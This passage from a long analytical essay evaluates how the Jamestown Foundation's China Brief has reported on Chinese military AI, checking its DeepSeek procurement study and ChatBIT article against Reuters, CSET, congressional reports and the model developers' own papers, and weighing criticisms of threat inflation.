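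An earlier article, *Embodied Intelligence* (Cheung, 2025), better shows how the journal handles industrial policy. Sunny Cheung, a Jamestown fellow, collected 30 national and local policy documents on robotics from 2015 to May 2025 and counted their keywords. "Humanoid robotics" appeared 256 times, "artificial intelligence" 244 times and "industrial supply chain" 180 times. "Special-purpose robotics", the official category that includes military robots and robots for hazardous work, appeared 48 times. These counts roughly indicate official attention, though a few long documents could account for most of the mentions.

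The article's most useful material is about money and manufacturing. Suzhou offers robotics research institutes up to 200 million renminbi ($28 million). Electric car makers can reuse their sensors, motors and batteries in robots. Chinese factories installed over 276,000 industrial robots in 2023, nearly six times as many as Japan's. Cheung distinguishes these from humanoid robots, which were still a small business worth about 2.8 billion renminbi ($380 million) in 2024.

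But he also calls the effort "tightly coordinated" while describing a "subsidy race" in which provinces and cities compete to produce the next national champion. Local governments that bid against each other are not obviously following a single plan, and they may waste a lot of money on duplicate factories. The article leaves military uses to a later part of the series, so it shows only that there is an industrial base the PLA could draw on.

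The journal was more cautious about "AI+", the programme to spread AI through the whole economy. According to CSET's translation of the policy, China wants more than 90 percent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2030, and a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* (Hope, 2025) traced the programme to almost a decade of local experiments and reported experts' warnings that existing uses were superficial. The 2030 target is evidence of ambition, but purchases are better evidence of what the PLA is trying to do with AI now.

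### The DeepSeek notices

In October 2025 China Brief published its most direct study of military AI purchases, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Cheung and Lau (2025) searched the PLA's online procurement platform for references to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable language models had become famous that January. Over six months they found dozens of documents in which buyers explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models.

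They also report that the platform posts about 25,000 notices a day. At that rate, it would post about 4.55 million in six months (25,000 × 182 days). If "dozens" means 24 to 96, DeepSeek appeared in between one in 190,000 and one in 47,000 notices.

Most of those notices have nothing to do with AI, so this tiny share doesn't mean DeepSeek is unimportant to the PLA. It would be fairer to compare the notices that mention DeepSeek with all the notices for AI systems, but Cheung and Lau do not give that number. Cheung told Reuters that he had analysed several hundred tenders. If 50 out of 500 mentioned DeepSeek, its share would be 10 percent, compared with about 0.001 percent of everything on the platform. The article does not explain how he chose the tenders, so neither percentage measures DeepSeek's share of military AI.

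Counting notices also gives a single server the same weight as a command system for a whole theatre. Judging scale would require knowing what the PLA paid, how many copies it received and how many people use them. The count shows that several military buyers wanted DeepSeek by name, but this could reflect a few experiments or the start of a large programme.

Procurement notices also come from different stages of a purchase. A tender records what a unit wants, and an award records which supplier it chose. Neither proves that the supplier delivered a working product or that soldiers use it. Cheung and Lau's summary says that procurement documents show the PLA "is adopting" systems like DeepSeek, a stronger claim than most of their evidence supports. Their conclusion more cautiously calls adoption "nascent".

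China Brief's analysis found that private companies had won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools. One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer maker that builds its machines mainly around Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips. The company is cleared for classified projects, and its defence contracts for AI hardware are worth tens of millions of renminbi.

Cheung and Lau infer that traditional state suppliers "are unable to meet this demand". That doesn't follow, because Shanxi 100 Trust might have won on price or because it is the only wholly private firm in a state programme for domestic computing. A contract for AI servers is also weaker evidence about DeepSeek than a contract for software built on its models, since the buyer can run other models on the same machines.

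The study is strongest where it reports disagreements among Chinese military researchers. Supporters at the National University of Defense Technology say that DeepSeek could combine radar, satellite and drone data for electronic warfare, and run close to the front when jamming cuts off a data centre. Others found that response times varied, results were hard to reproduce on a strained network, and tests were too small to be reliable. Some warned of leaks through open-source code and of "over-aggressive target assignments". These objections are good evidence because the researchers work within the system and had little to gain by criticising a national success.

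Cheung and Lau are less critical of the researchers' technical claims, and they pass on mistakes that affect whether the proposed uses are possible. They repeat that DeepSeek is about one-eighth the size of GPT-4 and can therefore run on drones, although OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size when it released the model. They also repeat a claim that DeepSeek's R1 is too large for small autonomous platforms, while the "more compact" V3 is better suited. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and both have 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Neither would fit on a small drone, although a much smaller model trained on R1's output might.

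### What Reuters could check

Cheung gave the study to Reuters before publication, and Reuters compared it with its own review of hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, which carried the Reuters story, reports that Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival model. This supports the study's central finding, but with fewer tenders. Reuters could not verify all of the tenders that Jamestown had seen.

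It also could not confirm Cheung's claim that the PLA was increasingly using contractors who said they used only Chinese hardware, though it did find demand for Huawei chips and use of them. But over two years, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology and a group of universities with defence links filed 35 patent applications that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, against 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend. Washington banned exports of the A100 to China in 2022. The researchers may have been using old stock, and patents are a poor guide to what combat units buy. Even so, the change to domestic chips looks less complete than the contractors' advertising suggests.

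Reuters could seldom tell whether anyone had built the systems. A November 2024 tender was for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, but Reuters couldn't find out whether they had been delivered. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not check the claim, and speed is of little use if the scenarios are unrealistic.

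In February 2025, the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that it said was powered by DeepSeek and could carry out support missions by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Unlike a tender, the unveiling is evidence of a product, but it also served as advertising, and Reuters could not establish how far the PLA had deployed such systems.

### Larger samples and later notices

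CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Bresnick's study of Chinese journals, has used much larger sets of records. In September 2025 it analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes were still leading suppliers, but many younger companies without reported state ownership also won contracts. In February 2026 CSET published a study of thousands of requests for proposals from the same two years.

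CSET's award data support China Brief's view that the PLA buys AI from suppliers well outside the traditional arms industry. They also suggest that Cheung and Lau's finding about private firms should not be extended from DeepSeek tools to military AI as a whole. The two CSET studies provide little evidence about DeepSeek itself because their records end in 2024, just before its models became famous.

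The most recent notices come from Congress, where the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on 20 November 2026 about Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The report is mainly about American companies' use of these models (House Select Committee on China, 2026, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*). Its 50 pages include 12 recommendations, one of which is a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The committees had a reason to emphasise the PLA's purchases, because the purchases help to make the case for those restrictions.

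IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes several of the notices. In October 2024 the PLA wanted models from the Chinese company Zhipu for an office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could support both Qwen and DeepSeek. In May it asked for comments on a project in which four families of Chinese models would write software and run AI agents on a network with no internet connection. In July it sought help with medical records in one notice, and in another it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems. The model was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

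These requests are consistent with China Brief's main finding that the PLA wants to use commercial Chinese models, and they extend it to more tasks and suppliers. DeepSeek was almost the only model named in the 2025 tenders that Reuters saw, but by 2026 some buyers were naming several. These few notices can't establish a trend, though buyers have an obvious reason to want a choice of models.

The notices do not show that DeepSeek or Alibaba helped the PLA, because a contractor can download and adapt an open-weight model without the developer's involvement. The committees separately reported that people associated with a bureau of the Cyberspace Force, one of the Strategic Support Force's successors, had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the two, but did not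 say what the visitors discussed.

IANS notes that the committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau, Reuters and CSET also worked from published records, which leave out secret purchases and rarely cover what happens to a system after the contract. Public notices may therefore overrepresent office software, servers and training tools, while the most sensitive weapons and intelligence systems never appear. The notices also can't show how well a model performs under jamming or whether a commander trusts its advice. For the cyber range, a contract award would show that the PLA had gone beyond asking for it, but only records of delivery and training would show that its hackers were learning to attack with DeepSeek.

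## Influence on Western views, and the criticism

Sunny Cheung had reached a worldwide audience before the DeepSeek study. In November 2024 he wrote in China Brief about ChatBIT, a chatbot that PLA researchers had built on a free American language model. Reuters ran a story on it the same day, and the article entered a policy debate among American commentators over whether companies should give such models away. The case allows an unusually good check on the journal's accuracy because the developers of the American model published its details.

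### The ChatBIT article

Six researchers from two AMS institutes and two civilian universities described ChatBIT in a June 2024 paper in the Chinese journal *National Defense Technology*. They wanted a model that could gather and analyse published material for military intelligence, which is roughly what China Brief's contributors do by hand.

The researchers started with Meta's Llama 13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, and trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) cites their paper for low-rank adaptation, a technique in which developers leave the original parameters unchanged and train small extra matrices that adjust the model's answers. This takes far less computing power than retraining the whole model.

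Cheung reports that ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another chatbot built on Llama, on BLEU and ROUGE, two scores based on the words and short phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. BLEU measures how much of the model's answer appears in the reference, and ROUGE mainly measures the reverse. A false answer can therefore outscore a correct one if its wording is closer to the reference. A model trained on military dialogue will also tend to phrase its answers more like a military reference answer. The scores are weak support for Cheung's conclusion that ChatBIT was good at "accurately interpreting nuanced military contexts".

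In sample answers the researchers also provided, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory, while Vicuna got it wrong. ChatBIT also explained a measure used to evaluate weapons more fully than Vicuna did. But the developers chose these examples, and a couple of questions can't establish much.

ChatBIT was one of several projects in the article. Engineers at AVIC, the state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar and a second program to make quick adjustments as the enemy manoeuvred. In a simulation, this raised the scores for successful jamming by about 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at the arms maker Norinco studied using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in training, and police researchers thought Llama could summarise incident reports.

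These papers support Cheung's main point, that Chinese defence and security researchers were experimenting with Llama in several fields. They are much weaker evidence that anyone was using it in operations. One of the article's headings describes Llama-based models as "deployed" for predictive policing and electronic warfare, but the text below it describes studies and a simulation. Cheung also writes that researchers built training data from classified documents, but his footnote cites an article about smart policing, which is an odd source for a claim about military secrets.

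### Checking the technology

The article says that Llama 13B, the base for ChatBIT, "is based on Llama 2", but its own details show that the base was the original Llama. It describes a model that Meta introduced in early 2023 and trained on one trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). This matches the first generation, which *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) introduced that February. Meta released the second generation in July, and *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 13-billion-parameter version was trained on two trillion tokens.

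The mistake affects the policy argument. Meta offered the first Llama to the research community and Llama 2 to the general public, including businesses. Cheung uses ChatBIT to criticise a "trust-based approach" to releasing technology, but the model behind it came from the more restricted release. Neither he nor Reuters explains how the AMS researchers got their copy.

A second mistake makes ChatBIT look much stronger than it was. Cheung writes that Vicuna had allegedly reached about 90 percent of GPT-4's performance, so a model that beat Vicuna would seem close to the best in the world. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the developers' own announcement, compares the model with the ChatGPT of the time, which was weaker than GPT-4. Cheung mistook GPT-4 for the competitor, but the developers used it to mark both models' answers to 80 questions. Vicuna's total was 92 percent of ChatGPT's. The developers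 called the test "fun and non-scientific".

The gap between the models is clearer on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, where the Llama 2 paper reports scores of 46.9 percent for the original Llama 13B and 86.4 percent for GPT-4. Further training on military dialogue could improve ChatBIT's answers about the PLA, but it is unlikely to have closed such a large gap in general knowledge.

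The researchers were more cautious than Cheung's article suggests. He writes that AMS experts thought ChatBIT's performance showed its "readiness for deployment", but he leaves out a warning in their paper that current language models invent too much to be used directly in open-source intelligence. Haver (2025) reports the warning in *Artificial Eyes*, a study of Chinese military intelligence for the security company Recorded Future. The researchers may have meant it as a reason for building a specialised model.

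China Brief's sourcing rules would not have caught these mistakes. Cheung supplied 21 footnotes, but checking which Llama model the PLA used required reading Meta's papers closely. Similar mistakes about model sizes appeared in China Brief's DeepSeek study a year later.

### What happened after publication

Pomfret and Pang broke the story for Reuters on 1 November 2024 in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. They had reviewed the paper themselves and quoted Cheung, who called it the first "substantial evidence" that PLA experts were systematically trying to use open models, especially Meta's. They did not credit him with finding the paper, so it is unclear whether Reuters would have had the story without him.

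The Reuters report was more careful than his about what ChatBIT could do. Reuters could not confirm its capabilities, and noted that the researchers had not said whether it was in service. But the report repeated the mistakes about Llama 2 and GPT-4. Reuters apparently corrected the Llama 2 mistake, since the story, as quoted four days later, refers to "an earlier Llama 13B".

Meta's terms forbid military use, and its director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. Nover reports in *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* that Meta also called the role of a "single, and outdated" American model irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI.

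Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, raised a more technical objection, calling 100,000 dialogues "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is misleading because the dialogues were added to the trillion tokens Llama had already been trained on. Vicuna's developers spent about $300 training Llama 13B on only 70,000 conversations, which raised its total score in their test from 513 to 694. Pineau was right to doubt that ChatBIT was a major advance, but a small dataset can make a model noticeably more useful. The low cost also means that the PLA could have run many such experiments without committing much to any of them.

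On 4 November, the Monday after the story, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. Futurism called the timing "certainly suspicious", but the dates do not support the idea that the article caused the change. On an investor call on 30 October, two days before the article appeared, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta was already working with the public sector to adopt Llama across the US government (Meta, 2024).

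The announcement also describes work that must have taken longer than a weekend. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, named 14 partner companies and reported that Lockheed Martin had already built Llama into its software. He did not mention ChatBIT. Other developers were moving in the same direction. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic had begun to accommodate intelligence work in July. Meta may have brought its announcement forward because of the bad publicity, but no public evidence shows that it did.

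The best criticism of the alarm came a day later, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024). The Washington think tank argued that Llama 13B was not very powerful and that China could already build models of similar quality. DeepSeek-V2.5, for example, rivalled the much larger Llama 3 70B on most benchmarks. Later evidence supports this argument. In the 2025 tenders that Reuters saw, the PLA asked almost exclusively for DeepSeek, so losing access to Llama would probably have done it little harm.

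The same post argued that Meta should not release much stronger models in future, since the Chinese military would adopt them at once. It supported the ENFORCE Act, a bill to allow export controls on dangerous AI models. ChatBIT is useful evidence for that narrower argument. To support his claim that Meta's licence terms were "paper tigers", Cheung needed to show only that PLA researchers had used the model, not that ChatBIT worked well. The article also called for "stronger oversight", but it is less clear what that could achieve once anyone can download a model. William Hannas of CSET told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China out of the "cookie jar".

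The episode gave both sides of an existing argument a new example. A Pentagon spokesman promised to keep monitoring competitors, as the Pentagon was already doing. Washington was finalising limits on American investment in Chinese AI that week, but had begun work on them long before. Writers also soon stopped mentioning Jamestown. Nover and the Foundation for American Innovation both credited only Reuters, so a citation count would miss any influence Cheung had through them.

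### Witnesses, books and careers

Jamestown also holds an annual conference in Washington on China's defence and security, and says its staff "routinely brief government officials from around the world". Its books give analysts room for longer arguments than the journal does. Later scholars have cited the chapter by John Costello and Peter Mattis on electronic warfare and Chinese information operations in *China's Evolving Military Strategy*, which Joe McReynolds edited in 2016. Another book, by Kevin McCauley, covers the PLA's plans to make its separate forces fight as one connected system.

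Congress often hears from the foundation. Cheung testified three months after the ChatBIT article, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *February 6 2025 Hearing Transcript* (2025) includes his prepared statement of nearly 30 pages. Mattis, now Jamestown's president, appears as a witness in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-33*, which Senator James Risch chaired. He also appears in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Joint House and Senate Hearing, 119 Congress*.

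An invitation to testify shows that a committee's members or staff value a witness or expect to agree with them. Showing that the testimony changed a decision would require further evidence, such as a bill that adopted the witness's proposal or an official who cited the testimony to explain a choice.

Agreement with the Pentagon is no better as a measure of China Brief's influence. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that the department's 2025 report on China lists unmanned systems, intelligence analysis, decision support, cyber operations and "information campaigns" as military uses of AI that Beijing was investing in. China Brief has covered all of these for years, but the Pentagon has its own translators and classified intelligence, so it could have reached the same list without reading the journal.

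Ideas also spread, more slowly, through analysts' careers. Costello was director of an office for strategy, policy and plans at the Department of Homeland Security in February 2019, according to a biographical note to a chapter he wrote with McReynolds. Three years earlier he had been writing for China Brief. Mattis has also moved between government and Jamestown. These analysts take their knowledge of Chinese sources into government, though there is no public record of how they used it.

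Cheung has worked with several of the same institutions. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Sunny Cheung* (2025) lists earlier research for the State Department and the defence publisher Janes, and a fellowship at the think tank SCSP. The Wilson Center's *Sunny Cheung* records a research fellowship there for 2026–2027 alongside his Jamestown post. Analysts move between these few organisations, often read the same Chinese papers and sometimes read each other's work, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement among unconnected analysts would be.

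The Human Rights Foundation's *Sunny Cheung* describes Cheung as an "exiled Hong Kong activist" and deputy editor of China Brief. His background gives him an obvious reason to distrust the Chinese government, as Jamestown's first clients had reason to distrust the Soviet one. It also gives him the language and a close knowledge of Chinese politics. Readers can judge his articles by their sources, which is harder to do with his comments to the press. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal quoted Cheung (2026), in *China Studies Fellow Sunny Cheung Interview for Wall Street Journal*, on a "growing consensus" in Chinese military writings that autonomous systems could outperform people on specific missions, but the quotation doesn't name any of the writings.

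### Political objections

In a 2013 profile, Militarist Monitor accuses the foundation of advancing a neoconservative agenda and having links to the CIA. Jamestown's founding and leadership confirm the links, and conservative foundations have funded much of its work. This background helps explain why Jamestown studies America's rivals and seldom asks whether America threatens them. It is not evidence that the CIA directs China Brief, and the profile does not cover the journal's later work on AI.

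Russia's complaints are about Jamestown publications other than China Brief. In 2007 its foreign ministry accused Jamestown of spreading slander about Chechnya and giving a platform to "supporters of terrorists", after the foundation held a debate on violence in neighbouring Ingushetia. Glen Howard, then Jamestown's president, replied that Russia was "intimidated by the power of the free word". In April 2020 the Russian prosecutor-general declared Jamestown an "undesirable organisation", a step towards banning it, and said that its publications encouraged separatism. The designation is a political judgement by a government that Jamestown criticises, and is not evidence for or against the accuracy of its articles on the PLA.

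China's defence ministry, the researchers and their institutions did not reply to Reuters about ChatBIT. Cheung's article opens with Lieutenant General He Lei, a former deputy head of the AMS, who had called for United Nations restrictions on AI in warfare. Cheung thinks this would suggest an interest in reducing the risks, but that "the opposite is true" because China is building military AI. Chinese officials could fairly object that a country can call for restrictions while building military AI. The United States had endorsed a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and its own contractors were adapting Llama for military planning that same week.

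### Does quoting the PLA inflate the threat?

A more serious criticism is that China Brief makes the PLA look stronger by quoting its most ambitious writers. Coverage of ChatBIT shows how this can happen without anyone inventing a fact. The model's researchers wrote that they would explore uses in planning and command "in the future". Cheung reported that they considered the model ready for deployment. The Foundation for American Innovation, which was trying to calm its readers, then wrote that the PLA "already had a Llama-derived model deployed", so within five months an experiment was being described as a working military system.

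Haver's study gives a more careful account of the same material. It cites Cheung and Reuters but also goes back to the Chinese paper. Haver does not vouch for the PLA's technical claims and warns that those who develop or sell such tools have reason to exaggerate. The study still concludes that Chinese military organisations have very likely adapted foreign models for intelligence work, but leaves open how far the PLA will rely on them.

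Haver also warns that Chinese counterintelligence could use AI to produce convincing false documents and mislead Western analysts who depend on published sources. China Brief links to originals and saves copies, but this does not show whether a document is genuine. Checking a claim against several kinds of evidence, such as patents, tenders and organisational records, offers better protection.

The journal's other articles count against the idea that it deliberately exaggerates. Hope described an officer corps weakened by corruption and purges, and quoted a top general's complaint about fragmented work. Dahm warned that Western analysts had overstated the Strategic Support Force's role in psychological operations, and Tang reported that the PLA itself had criticized its theorists for exaggerating. Cheung's DeepSeek article with Kai-shing Lau gave much more space to Chinese researchers' doubts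 than his ChatBIT article had.

AI is also only part of what the journal publishes. In the 31 October issue (Jamestown Foundation, 2025), the DeepSeek study takes up seven pages, alongside articles of similar or greater length on Taiwan, Ukrainian naval drones and the gas trade. But newspapers and congressional staff rarely need an article about a PLA weakness as urgently as one about a new weapon, so readers who know China Brief only through the press will get a more alarming picture than its subscribers do.

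Jamestown's advertising adds to this problem. On its history page, the foundation says its analysts have "repeatedly called the most important developments correctly" and gives the importance of military-civil fusion as an example, but it names no article, date or forecast. The policy has mattered, as CSET's records of military contracts with younger private companies suggest. But Xi made it a national strategy in 2015, and recognising its importance after that took little foresight. To earn the credit, Jamestown would have to cite an earlier article that made a specific prediction other analysts doubted, and also list the calls it got wrong. Costello's 2016 forecasts about the Strategic Support Force are a better advertisement for the journal because they were specific enough to check.
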